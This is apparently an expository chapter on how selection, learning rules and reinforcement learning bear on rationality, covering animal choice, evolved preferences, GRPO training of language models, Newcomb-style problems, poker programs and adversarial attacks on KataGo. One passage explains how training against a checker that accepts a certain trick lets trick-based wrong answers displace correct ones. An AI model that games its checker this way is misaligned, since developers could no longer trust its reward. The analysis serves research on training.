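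Some violations may be side effects of how an animal's nervous system works rather than responses to useful information. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, worms preferred one smell to another by about two to one when the third option was neutral. Replacing the neutral option with a third smell reversed the preference, again by about two to one, even though only about 10% of the worms chose the new smell. The paper traces such effects to the way smells interact within single sensory neurons. Unless the third smell predicts something about food, the reversal looks more like a side effect of this interaction than a useful rule for choosing.

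Experimenters also have to keep the animal's condition constant, since hungry and well-fed birds may reasonably make different choices. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* points out that tests of rationality are difficult because an option's value depends on the chooser's state as well as on the option's properties.

Many animals choose consistently. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* reports no violations of transitivity when mice chose between rewards that differed in volume or probability. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) found that male flies' choices among females from different genetic lines followed a consistent order, and that these choices helped the males produce more offspring.

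### Choosing by regret

Selection may even favour players who do not represent their payoffs accurately. Galeazzi and Franke compare ways of choosing across many randomly generated games, in which players do not know what their opponents will do. Cautious players pick the action with the best worst case. Some judge this by their actual fitness payoffs, and others by *regret*, the difference between what they get and the most they could have got against the opponent's action.

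In the matching game used earlier (2 each for matching on A, 1 each for matching on B), either action could earn nothing, so a cautious player who compares worst-case fitness is indifferent and tosses a coin. A player who minimises regret chooses A, because choosing A when the opponent chooses B forgoes 1, while choosing B when the opponent chooses A forgoes 2. Two regret minimisers get 2 each, while two coin-tossers average 0.75 each.

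In simulations of 100,000 two-action games with payoffs from 0 to 10, regret minimisers averaged about 6.66 and the cautious players who looked at fitness averaged about 6.49. Galeazzi and Franke also prove that regret minimisers do better across all symmetric two-action games with independently drawn payoffs, if at least three payoff values are possible.

The advantage disappears if players assign definite probabilities to their opponents' actions. For each action an opponent might take, calculating regret subtracts the same amount from all of a player's payoffs, so her ranking of her actions doesn't change. In games with up to ten actions, cautious regret minimisers averaged about 6.6 against each other, while players who treated all of the opponent's actions as equally likely averaged about 6.9, whether they used regret or fitness. Regret therefore helps players who guard against the worst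 case, but that caution was the larger handicap in these games.

### Why creatures might have preferences at all

A creature could in principle inherit a list of responses instead of preferences. Robson compares how much information each requires. Suppose 100 kinds of food can appear in pairs. A complete list needs an instruction for each of the 4,950 possible pairs, while a creature that assigns a value to each food needs only 100 values and a way to compare them. Choices based on these values are automatically transitive.

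Values also help with new situations. If past selection has made nourishing food pleasant, an animal can learn which foods are good for it from the pleasure of eating them. It cannot learn this by counting its offspring, because it has too few of them and they arrive too late. Robson argues that such values let an individual benefit from the experience of its many ancestors.

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* extends this reasoning to social interactions. If each new kind of interaction needs its own rule, having all these rules may reduce fitness enough for selection to favour agents that consistently maximise some utility function, possibly one that includes others' payoffs.

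This is a good reason to expect something like consistent preferences, and the selection argument does not otherwise provide one. But it relies on each option having roughly the same value wherever it appears. In the example with rich and poor places, 100 fixed values would not be enough, because the value of each option depends on what else is present.

Limited perception also makes fixed values less useful. Suppose an animal can only classify food as good or bad, and chooses at random between two items in the same class. Robson shows that it makes the fewest errors if the dividing line is at the median of the food it encounters. It then chooses wrongly a quarter of the time. If the food supply improves, the line should move up, and some items that used to seem good will now seem bad. With nine dividing lines, errors fall to 5%, so an animal with finer perception behaves more like one with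 fixed values. Robson cites an experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz in which many of the monkeys' neurons responded to whichever of two rewards the monkey preferred, instead of to a particular reward.

### When a taste for aggression pays

In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a model in which individuals inherit preferences and choose whatever best satisfies them, and the resulting payoffs determine how fast those preferences spread. Preferences need not match payoffs, so researchers can use the model to study whether selection would make them match. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) surveys three decades of such work.

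The Hawk-Dove game shows how a mismatch between preferences and payoffs can be an advantage. Two Hawks get −1 each, two Doves get 1 each, and a Hawk who meets a Dove gets 2 while the Dove gets 0. Ordinary players care only about these payoffs. Aggressive players also enjoy fighting, enough to play Hawk against anyone. If players can see each other's type, an ordinary player plays Dove against an aggressive one. Two ordinary players play the equilibrium, in which each chooses Hawk half the time.

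| Payoff to the row player | Against ordinary | Against aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Aggressive** | 2 | −1 |

A rare aggressive player earns 2 while almost everyone else earns 0.5, so aggression spreads. The two types do equally well when 60% of the population is aggressive, but everyone then earns only 0.2. When two aggressive players meet, either would earn more by backing down. Their taste for fighting keeps them from doing so, but it also makes ordinary players give way to them.

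A visible preference therefore works as a commitment. In the small ultimatum game of the previous section, a responder known to accept anything is offered 2, while one known to hate unfair offers is offered 5. She still loses 2 if she rejects a low offer, but she rarely receives one.

If players can't see each other's preferences, the advantage disappears. Ordinary players can respond only to how often the whole population plays Hawk. As long as fewer than half of the players are aggressive, ordinary players play Hawk less often to compensate, and everyone earns 0.5. If 60% are aggressive, ordinary players all play Dove and earn 0.4, while aggressive players earn 0.2 and decline.

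### What stable preferences look like

In 2007 Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya analysed hidden and visible preferences in a wide range of games, allowing any preferences to appear. They found that when preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in fitness payoffs, and every strict equilibrium of that game is stable. Players therefore behave as if they wanted to maximise fitness, even if they want something else. When preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that it gives the highest fitness payoff players can get when all of them use the same strategy.

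Efficiency comes from the same mechanism as the secret handshake, with visible preferences as the signal. In the Hawk-Dove population with 60% aggressive players, mutants who play Dove with each other and otherwise behave like ordinary players would spread, because they would earn 1 with each other and do no worse than ordinary players against everyone else.

Visible preferences can also sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose players prefer to match their opponents, cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. If two of them coordinate on cooperation, each earns 3. When they see that an opponent always prefers to defect, they defect too, and that opponent earns 1.

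Whether players could fake such preferences matters a great deal. Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution*, objects that when visible preferences differ from fitness, a mutant could gain by displaying those preferences while pursuing fitness. Such mutants are the imposters in Robson's handshake model. Costly or involuntary signals might keep them out, but assuming that everyone can see preferences does not solve the problem.

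When players can only partly observe each other's preferences, stability depends on the kind of information they get. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that an inefficient strict equilibrium can become unstable if players have even a tiny chance of seeing their opponent's exact preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that all strict equilibria remain stable if players instead receive an almost uninformative signal, however often they receive it.

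Selection favours behaviour that serves the individual's own payoff when preferences are hidden and meetings are random. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) shows that assortment changes this even when preferences stay hidden. Players in the model give weight 1 − κ to their own payoff and weight κ to the payoff they would get if their opponent acted as they do. A player with κ = 0 is selfish, and a player with κ = 1 does what would be best if everyone did it. The stable value of κ equals the degree of assortment, which earlier examples called r.

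In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, such a player who expects her opponent to cooperate values cooperation at 3 and defection at 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ, so she cooperates if κ is above 1/2. If she expects her opponent to defect, she values cooperation at 3κ and defection at 1, so she cooperates if κ is above 1/3. Under selection among fixed strategies, 1/2 is also the threshold for cooperation to resist invasion, and 1/3 is the threshold for it to invade.

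An altruist who adds a fraction r of her partner's payoff to her own repeats the error in Hamilton's test on clones. With r = 0.6, she values cooperating with a cooperator at 4.8 and defecting against one at 5, so she defects, although selection at that level of assortment favours cooperation. Partly moral preferences avoid the error because they give weight to what would happen if both players acted alike.

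These models assume that players have consistent preferences and reach an equilibrium given those preferences. They therefore show which goals selection would give to agents who already choose rationally, but not that selection makes agents rational. The selection argument is also weaker when players can see each other's preferences, because an economist who knew only the fitness payoffs would then predict the wrong behaviour for aggressive players.

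### Whether it pays to reason about others

Strategic reasoning is the most demanding of the three meanings of rationality, and it may bring no advantage in a game that never changes. In *Evolution of Smartn Players* (Stahl, 1993), players with different degrees of intelligence compete, and simple types survive alongside clever ones because a player who inherits the right action earns as much as one who works it out.

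If thinking itself reduces fitness, for instance because a brain uses energy, selection gradually replaces clever players with simple ones who take the same actions. This can happen only if some simple players take the right action, and clever players may do better until that action becomes common.

Thinking further ahead than others can also be a disadvantage in itself. In the *level-k* model of unfamiliar games, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to an opponent who acts at random, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. In the laboratory experiment's Hawk-Dove game, two Hawks got 0 each, two Doves got 9 each, and a Hawk who met a Dove got 15 while the Dove got 3. Against random play, Hawk earns 7.5 on average and Dove earns 6, so level-1 players choose Hawk. Level-2 players foresee this and choose Dove. When the two types meet, the level-1 player gets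 15 and the level-2 player gets 3. If these are the only types, selection leads to a population with two thirds at level 1 and one third at level 2.

That population's play is an equilibrium of this game, but its members reason the same way in other games, where the same mix of types may be far from equilibrium. Mohlin (2009) finds that the evolution of such types does not in general lead to Nash play in unfamiliar games. Under plausible assumptions, different and relatively unsophisticated types coexist, which matches how people behave in experiments when they first play a game.

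Reasoning can have a clear advantage when the set of games changes. *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2016) compares players who learn what others prefer with less sophisticated players who do not. Sophisticated players can apply what they have learned about an opponent to a game they have never played. *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"* (Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson, 2014) describes an environment in which the set of possible games keeps growing.

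Preferences are worth learning because there are far fewer of them than there are games. Suppose the first player goes left or right, then the second player does, and each of the four paths leads to a different outcome. With 10 possible outcomes, there are 5,040 such games, counting left and right as different, but only 45 pairs of outcomes for the second player to compare. An eleventh outcome adds 2,880 games and only 10 comparisons. A first player who learns each game separately has to guess the first time she plays each new one, while one who has seen which outcomes the second player prefers can predict the second player's response even in games that neither of them has played.

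Robalino and Robson find that this advantage survives if sophistication reduces fitness by a suitably small amount. In a simple illustration of why novelty matters, a fraction v of encounters are new, and reasoning adds b to fitness in each new encounter but subtracts c in every encounter. Reasoning then spreads if vb is greater than c. If b is 1 and c is 0.01, more than one encounter in 100 must be new for reasoning to spread. If the game never changes, v falls to zero once everyone knows the right action, and any c above zero eliminates the reasoners. If new outcomes stopped arriving in Robalino and Robson's setting, players who learn each game separately would also eventually catch up.

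The advantage also depends on opponents having stable preferences to learn. If an opponent's ranking of two outcomes changed with the other outcomes on offer, as in the example of the foraging animal, her choices in past games would poorly predict her choices in new ones. So selection for consistent preferences and selection for reasoning about opponents' preferences may depend on each other.

Understanding others can benefit each individual but leave the population worse off. An ordinary Hawk-Dove player who recognises that an opponent is aggressive backs down and gets 0, whereas one who failed to recognise the aggression and played Hawk half the time would average −0.5. But the taste for aggression spreads only because others recognise it and give way, and its spread reduces everyone's payoff from 0.5 to 0.2.

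## Reinforcement learning as a selection process

Selection can act on the behaviour of a single learner as well as on a population. In reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought higher rewards. Its *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability based on what the learner observes. A policy of playing Rock with probability 60% corresponds to a population in which 60% play Rock, and an increase in an action's probability corresponds to the action spreading through the population.

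Weibull traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1898 "law of effect", according to which people tend to repeat choices that have led to good outcomes. Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller turned this into a mathematical model in 1951, and John Cross published the version below in 1973.

### From rewards to the replicator equation

In Cross's model, two people play a game repeatedly, and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A player who chooses action i and receives payoff V raises the probability xᵢ of choosing i again by δV(1 − xᵢ), where δ is a small step size. She lowers the probability of every other action j by δVxⱼ, so the probabilities still sum to 1. For example, if δ is 0.1 and she earns 0.8 from one of two equally likely actions, the probability of that action rises from 50% to 54%.

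To find the average change in xᵢ, add up what happens after each possible choice. With probability xᵢ she plays i, which raises xᵢ by δuᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on average. With probability xⱼ she plays another action j, which lowers xᵢ by δuⱼxᵢ. The expected change is therefore

δ[xᵢuᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − xᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼuⱼ] = δxᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

This is the replicator equation, with δ as the unit of time. The player never calculates the average payoff or compares two actions. Every action, even a bad one, becomes more probable when she uses it, but better actions get larger increases and so make the others less probable.

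The calculation gives only the average change, and a learner's actual change varies randomly around it. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that this variation averages out as the step size δ shrinks and the number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/δ. After any fixed amount of time, measured as δ times the number of rounds, the players' probabilities approach those given by the replicator equation with a separate population for each player.

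In the long run, the learning process can differ from the replicator equation. Weibull gives the example of a player who earns the same whatever she does. Under the replicator equation, equal shares stay equal. But a learner becomes slightly more likely to repeat her first choice, each repetition reinforces it further, and she eventually settles on one action by chance. Börgers and Sarin proved that both players end up with a single fixed action in every finite two-player game. In matching pennies, one of them then loses every round, and the small positive payoff for losing keeps reinforcing the losing action. This resembles fixation in a small population, and a smaller step size delays it just as a larger population would.

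### How policy gradients slow down rare actions

Modern systems usually learn by a different rule. A neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters, gives each action a score. A function called *softmax* then makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its score. *Policy gradient* methods adjust the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. If each action has its own separate score yᵢ, that direction is

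dyᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

Under softmax, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The replicator equation changes that logarithm at the rate uᵢ − uⱼ, so it corresponds to

dyᵢ/dt = uᵢ − ū

The policy gradient has an extra factor, the action's own probability, so the score of an action with a probability of 1% rises a hundred times more slowly than under replicator learning. The table shows how long the better of two actions takes to reach a probability of 50% when it earns 1 more than the other.

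| Starting probability of the better action | Replicator equation | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |

The factor can also increase a worse action's probability relative to a better one's. Suppose three actions earn 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy plays them with probabilities of 1%, 49% and 50%. The average reward is 0.45, so the scores of the first two actions both rise, but the second-best action's score rises 40 times as fast. The best action's probability falls to about 0.03% before it recovers, and it takes over 30,000 units of time to match the second-best action's. Under the replicator equation, it takes 39. The proof that selection eliminates dominated strategies relied on the log ratio always moving in favour of the better action, so it does not cover policy gradients.

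Slow recovery matters most when opponents change. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) tested a learner at matching pennies against an opponent who played heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest. The learner won by matching the opponent, and it also had a third action that forfeited the round. With the policy gradient, the learner earned less than it would have by always playing tails, and this shortfall grew in proportion to the number of rounds. By the time the opponent switched, the learner played tails so rarely that the score for tails could hardly rise.

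For *multiplicative weights*, an older method, the shortfall stayed constant. A learner using this method keeps a weight for each action and multiplies it after every round by e^(ηu), where u is what the action earned or would have earned and η is a step size. The learner then plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. This is a discrete-time version of the replicator equation. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* shows that a wider family of learning rules shares some of the replicator equation's properties, including the elimination of dominated strategies.

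Hennes and colleagues' method, Neural Replicator Dynamics, brings this behaviour to neural networks by removing the extra factor. It moves each score by uᵢ − ū and adjusts the network's parameters to produce the new scores. This changes one line of the usual algorithm. The method is identical to multiplicative weights when there is only one decision to make and each action has a separate score. In tests on two small forms of poker and the card game Goofspiel, with rewards that reversed during training, it approached equilibrium faster than the policy gradient and ended closer to it. However, Hennes and colleagues prove their guarantees only for tables of separate scores.

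A disadvantage of the faster response is that updates vary more when the learner sees only the reward for the action it took, as is usually the case. An action with a probability of 1% comes up about once in a hundred rounds, so to match the replicator equation, the learner has to make each update from it a hundred times larger. Cross's rule does this too. With δ at 0.1, a single reward of 0.8 raises an action's probability from 1% to about 9%. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows this greater variance in Neural Replicator Dynamics and proposes a method between it and softmax policy gradient.

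### Language models and group-relative training

Developers now use a policy gradient method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to train language models on mathematics and programming. According to *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), these models include DeepSeek-R1. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a checking program typically gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the others. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards, and makes answers with positive results more probable. The group's average stands in for ū, the population average in the replicator equation. Older methods estimated this average with a second neural network, and *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a statistical justification for using the group instead.

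Two recent analyses treat GRPO as a form of replicator dynamics but disagree about what happens among correct answers. *Rate or Fate* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) keeps the extra softmax factor. If two correct answers have probabilities of 40% and 10%, the first one's score rises four times as fast, and the answer that was most probable at the start takes over. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) assumes updates that follow the replicator equation itself. Both answers then grow at the same rate, and their ratio stays at four to one except for chance variation in which answers the model writes, which acts like genetic drift between equally fit types.

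An experiment in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) fits the first analysis better. A policy started with three correct answers, and GRPO trained it for 300 steps. One answer came to dominate even when all three started out equally probable. The ratio between it and the others rose steadily, whereas drift alone would have moved it up and down at random. Chance made one answer slightly more probable, and the softmax factor then widened the gap. Common answers have an advantage here, as they do among imitators who follow the majority. The method a trained model uses most may therefore be the one it started out using most, with no advantage over the others.

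### How training differs from natural selection

Each member of a population carries its own strategy, but a neural network produces all its behaviour from one set of parameters, so rewarding one answer also changes the probabilities of others. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) compare the directions in which the parameters would have to move to make each of two answers more probable. If the directions are similar, rewarding one answer also makes the other more probable, and if they are opposed, it makes the other less probable. In their tests on mathematics problems, solutions that used the same method helped each other much more than solutions that used different methods, some of which hurt each other.

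A way of answering can spread to problems where it lowers the reward because it raises the reward on other problems. Suppose a shortcut raises the reward by 0.2 on 90% of problems and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest, and shared parameters make the network equally likely to use it on both. The shortcut raises the average reward by 0.18 − 0.05 = 0.13, so it spreads, even though avoiding it on the remaining 10% would be better. Animals' foraging rules can fail in the laboratory for the same reason. A network that learned to distinguish the two kinds of problem would avoid the loss, so sharing parameters weakens the selection argument most in rare situations that resemble common ones.

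Sharing may also make long training harmful. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy fell abruptly late in training in two model families and under five training methods. They argue that training concentrates the model on one strategy, while good performance requires several. The drop is clear in their experiments, but the theorem behind their explanation assumes a particular relationship between step size and answer length.

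Natural selection works on random mutations, while a policy gradient calculates how to change the parameters. This makes training far more efficient, since most random changes to millions of parameters would achieve nothing. But the calculation uses only the actions that the policy tries. Rad and colleagues point out that GRPO cannot create a correct answer with a starting probability of zero. Softmax probabilities never reach zero, but an answer with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 attempts, so the variation that selection needs is usually missing.

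Some training does use random variation. *Evolution strategies* make many slightly altered copies of a network's parameters, test each copy, and move the parameters towards the copies that did best. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that evolution strategies preserve a broader range of reasoning than GRPO does. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) proposes them to widen the range of solutions a model can find.

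Reinforcement learning also differs from natural selection in that its measure of success can be wrong. Developers choose the reward, and behaviour that scores well spreads whether or not it achieves what they wanted. Fitness cannot be wrong in this way because it is the rate of leaving copies. Rad and colleagues analyse a checker that makes mistakes. Let J be the share of correct answers that it passes minus the share of wrong answers that it passes. Correct answers take over if J is positive, with the checker's mistakes only slowing the process, and wrong answers take over if J is negative. When they trained a small model to write Python programs and corrupted the rewards to varying degrees, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

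This result is reassuring about random mistakes, but it assumes that the checker accepts all wrong answers at the same rate. Suppose a checker passes 90% of correct answers, 10% of ordinary wrong answers, and every wrong answer that uses a certain trick. If the trick is rare at first, J is close to 0.8 and training initially improves accuracy. But answers that use the trick get an average reward of 1, compared with 0.9 for correct answers, so under the replicator equation they eventually displace the correct ones.

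Developers also choose the starting point. A language model first learns to predict text that people have written, so its initial policy imitates human behaviour. If it plays an equilibrium after training, it may have learned to do so from that text, which includes explanations of game theory and examples of people playing games, rather than through selection. The starting point can also limit what training changes, since GRPO often includes a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. With a penalty of strength β, the log of the ratio between two answers' probabilities settles at its starting value plus the difference in their rewards divided by β. If two answers start out equally probable, their rewards differ by 0.1 and β is 0.05, the worse one keeps about 12% of their combined probability however long training continues.

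Most theorems about selection describe long-run outcomes, but training ends after a finite time. Rad and colleagues calculate that under GRPO with a perfect checker, the probability of a wrong answer eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. At that rate, reducing it from 1% to 0.01% takes about nine times as long as all the training up to that point. Under the replicator equation with a fixed payoff gap, each reduction by a factor of 100 takes the same additional time. If developers then freeze the policy and release the system, opponents can look for weaknesses that it can no longer correct.

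### Whether there is a game to be rational in

Much training involves no opponent. When a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, the reward does not depend on what any other learner does, so each answer's payoff uᵢ stays fixed. Under the replicator equation, the average reward then changes at the rate

dū/dt = Σ xᵢ(uᵢ − ū)uᵢ

which is the variance of the rewards and therefore never negative. The average reward keeps rising towards that of the best answer the policy can produce, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where selection lowers it. Success at such tasks supports the claim that training finds good actions, as Friedman claimed for firms in a market. It is no evidence that training leads to equilibrium, because no other player is present.

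Adding an opponent isn't enough if the opponent never changes. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) notes that a game against fixed opponents reduces to an ordinary learning problem for one agent. A learner that trains against someone who always plays Rock will learn to play Paper every time, which is a best reply to that opponent, but any opponent who can adapt will switch to Scissors.

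When an agent's opponents also learn, its payoffs change with their policies, as happens between separate populations of buyers and sellers. *Strat-Reasoner* (2026), for example, extends GRPO to language models that play games with other agents. Such training is a real test of the selection argument, and the earlier results on cycles and on rules that cannot reach equilibrium are relevant to it.

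### When the environment responds to the policy

An environment can also react to a learner's policy without containing another learner. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers cannot tell which it has chosen, and the careful days go better. But if the car then always drives carefully and people learn this, they cut in front of it more often, and careful driving no longer does as well as it did when the car was switching.

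Bell and colleagues name these environments after Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. An agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that contains a small prize. A predictor has put a large prize in the closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the open one. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the agent's policy. If the policy takes only the closed box with probability p, the predictor puts 10 in that box with probability p. The open box contains 5. For any given p, taking only the closed box earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 5 more. But the policy earns 5 + 5p on average, which is highest when it always takes only the closed box.

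*Value-based* learners estimate the reward for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. If such a learner's policy settles down and its estimates become accurate, every action it still uses must be the best available given that policy. Otherwise another action would have a higher estimate, and the learner would switch to it. Philosophers call such a policy *ratifiable*. In Newcomb's problem the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so a learner that settles down earns 5 when it could have earned 10.

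If the learner plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a learner can settle only on defection, although always cooperating would earn it 3 per round instead of 1.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between two cities, and Death, who knows the agent's policy, goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. Whichever city the agent favours is more dangerous, so the only ratifiable policy is to choose each half the time. A common kind of learner picks the action with the highest estimate except for occasional random trials, so it never mixes evenly and its policy never converges. Learners that use softmax can mix, and in a version of the problem where the right mixture was uneven,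 they reliably found it if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously to the policy, but learners may be unable to reach it. They construct a problem with three actions in which an even mixture is the only ratifiable policy, and a softmax learner that comes close to it moves away again. The same seems to happen in Rock-Paper-Scissors against an opponent that uses the learner's own policy, when a win is worth 1 and a loss −10. In their simulations, learners kept switching between the three moves, which resembles the outward spiral that the replicator equation gives when losses are larger than wins. They have not proved that these learners never converge.

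Even if a learner's policy never settles, the share of time it spends on each action may. For learners that almost always choose the action with the highest estimated value, Bell and colleagues prove that if these shares settle, every action that keeps a positive share must earn the same reward under a policy that always plays it. In the earlier matching game, always playing A earns 2 against an opponent with the same policy, and always playing B earns 1. So such a learner can't settle into dividing its time between A and B in fixed shares.

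These results seem to conflict with Skyrms's finding that selection can favour strictly dominated strategies when types tend to meet their own kind. They differ because selection in a population compares whole policies, while the value-based learner compares actions under a single policy. In a population where the predictor reads each member's policy, those who always take one box earn 10 and those who always take both earn 5, so taking one box spreads. Under any given policy, however, taking both boxes earns more. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work in which learners assign values to whole policies and come to choose the policy with the highest expected reward.

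Bell and colleagues leave policy gradient methods for future work, but with their payoffs for Newcomb's problem, the standard update would make taking both boxes more likely. It compares the rewards of actions under the current policy, where taking both boxes always earns 5 more, and doesn't account for how changing the policy would affect the predictor. Evolution strategies compare the total reward of whole policies, so they would favour taking one box if the predictor responded to each altered copy of the network. Two training methods with the same reward can therefore produce opposite behaviour.

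## What agents trained on games learn to play

When an agent trains by playing a game, its reward can be the game's payoff, so the selection argument directly predicts what it will learn. The prediction is most accurate in two-player poker, where programs have come very close to equilibrium. It is less accurate in Go, where superhuman programs have lost to opponents trained to beat them, and in simulated markets, where pricing algorithms often settle on prices well above the one-shot equilibrium. Language models test the prediction less directly, because developers have mostly not trained them on the games researchers use to study them.

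### Poker

Two-player poker is a zero-sum game, since one player wins whatever the other loses. The most successful poker programs use *counterfactual regret minimisation*. Each program plays against itself and tracks the regret for each action, which is the running total of what that action would have earned minus what the program actually earned. It then chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret, treating negative regret as zero.

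Suppose a player of Rock-Paper-Scissors starts with Rock and loses to Paper, for a score of −1. Paper would have scored 0, so its regret is 1. Scissors would have scored 1, so its regret is 2. In the next round the player chooses Paper with probability one third and Scissors with probability two thirds.

In poker, the program keeps separate regret totals for each situation it can distinguish by its own cards and the bets so far. It weights each regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's play would lead to that situation if the program did everything it could to get there. According to *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), the regret for the whole game is at most the sum of these regrets, so the program can work on each situation separately. The guaranteed limit on average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so halving that limit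 takes four times as many rounds.

Low regret leads to equilibrium because the game is zero-sum. Suppose player 1 has won v per round on average, and neither player's average regret exceeds ε. Then no fixed strategy would have earned player 1 more than v + ε per round against player 2's average strategy. Player 2 has averaged −v, and no fixed strategy would have earned her more than −v + ε against player 1's average strategy. Since she wins what he loses, his average strategy earns at least v − ε whatever she does. If both play their average strategies, he earns at least v − ε and could earn at most v + ε by changing, so he can gain at most 2ε, and the same holds for her.

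The proof covers only average strategies. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) notes that under most versions of the method the current strategy does not converge, so the program's designers store the average strategy and play that instead. A population under natural selection can likewise circle forever around an equilibrium that it matches on average, but its members play the current mix rather than the average.

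An improved version, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero after each round, so an action that starts to do well is played again without first making up for past losses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that its error falls roughly in proportion to 1/T in practice. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used it to essentially solve heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 3 × 10¹⁷ states. Even an opponent who knew the resulting strategy and replied perfectly would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. This amount is the strategy's *exploitability*, which is zero at equilibrium. More recent versions, such as the one in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025), use neural networks, and researchers still measure their distance from equilibrium by exploitability.

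Poker is a far larger game when players can bet any amount. In 2017 a program called Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em over 120,000 hands, winning about 0.147 big blinds per hand. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how it calculated a rough plan for the whole game and worked out the details of particular situations during play. The result shows that Libratus was stronger than those four people, but not how much a perfect opponent could have won from it. A program can beat professionals and still lose heavily to such an opponent. Also in 2017, Viliam Lisý and Bowling tested other leading no-limit programs by searching for good replies to their play, and found that the programs approximated equilibrium poorly.

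Outside two-player zero-sum games, low regret guarantees much less. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) explains that low-regret play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of joint play from which no player would gain by committing to one strategy throughout. In the earlier matching game (2 each for A, 1 each for B), suppose both players choose A in odd rounds and B in even rounds, so that each averages 1.5. Always playing A would have averaged 1 and always playing B 0.5, so neither player has any regret. But each player's average strategy is to choose A or B with equal probability, and these average strategies are not an equilibrium because the best reply to such a player is to play A every time.

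The guarantee also fails in zero-sum games with three players. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) reports that regret minimisation reached an approximate equilibrium in three-player Kuhn poker, a tiny game, but not in the slightly larger Leduc hold'em. A program called Pluribus still beat professionals at six-player hold'em in 2019. Evidently, a program can play very well even when nobody can show that it plays an equilibrium.

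### Go

Go is also a two-player game of pure conflict, but it has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for any program to keep a total for each. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022, uses a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search then looks ahead from the suggested moves. KataGo trains by playing itself, and its network learns to imitate the search's choices and to predict who will win.

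Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for its response to a position, but had no access to the network's parameters. Training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
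|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The last two win rates rest on only 50 games each, but they leave little doubt that searching more positions does not solve the problem.

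The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program in over 90% of games without a computer's help.

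An equilibrium player could not lose like this. Go has no hidden information, so backward induction gives an optimal strategy that doesn't require randomising, and at least one colour never loses if it plays optimally. An equilibrium player that took each colour equally often would therefore lose at most half its games against any opponent.

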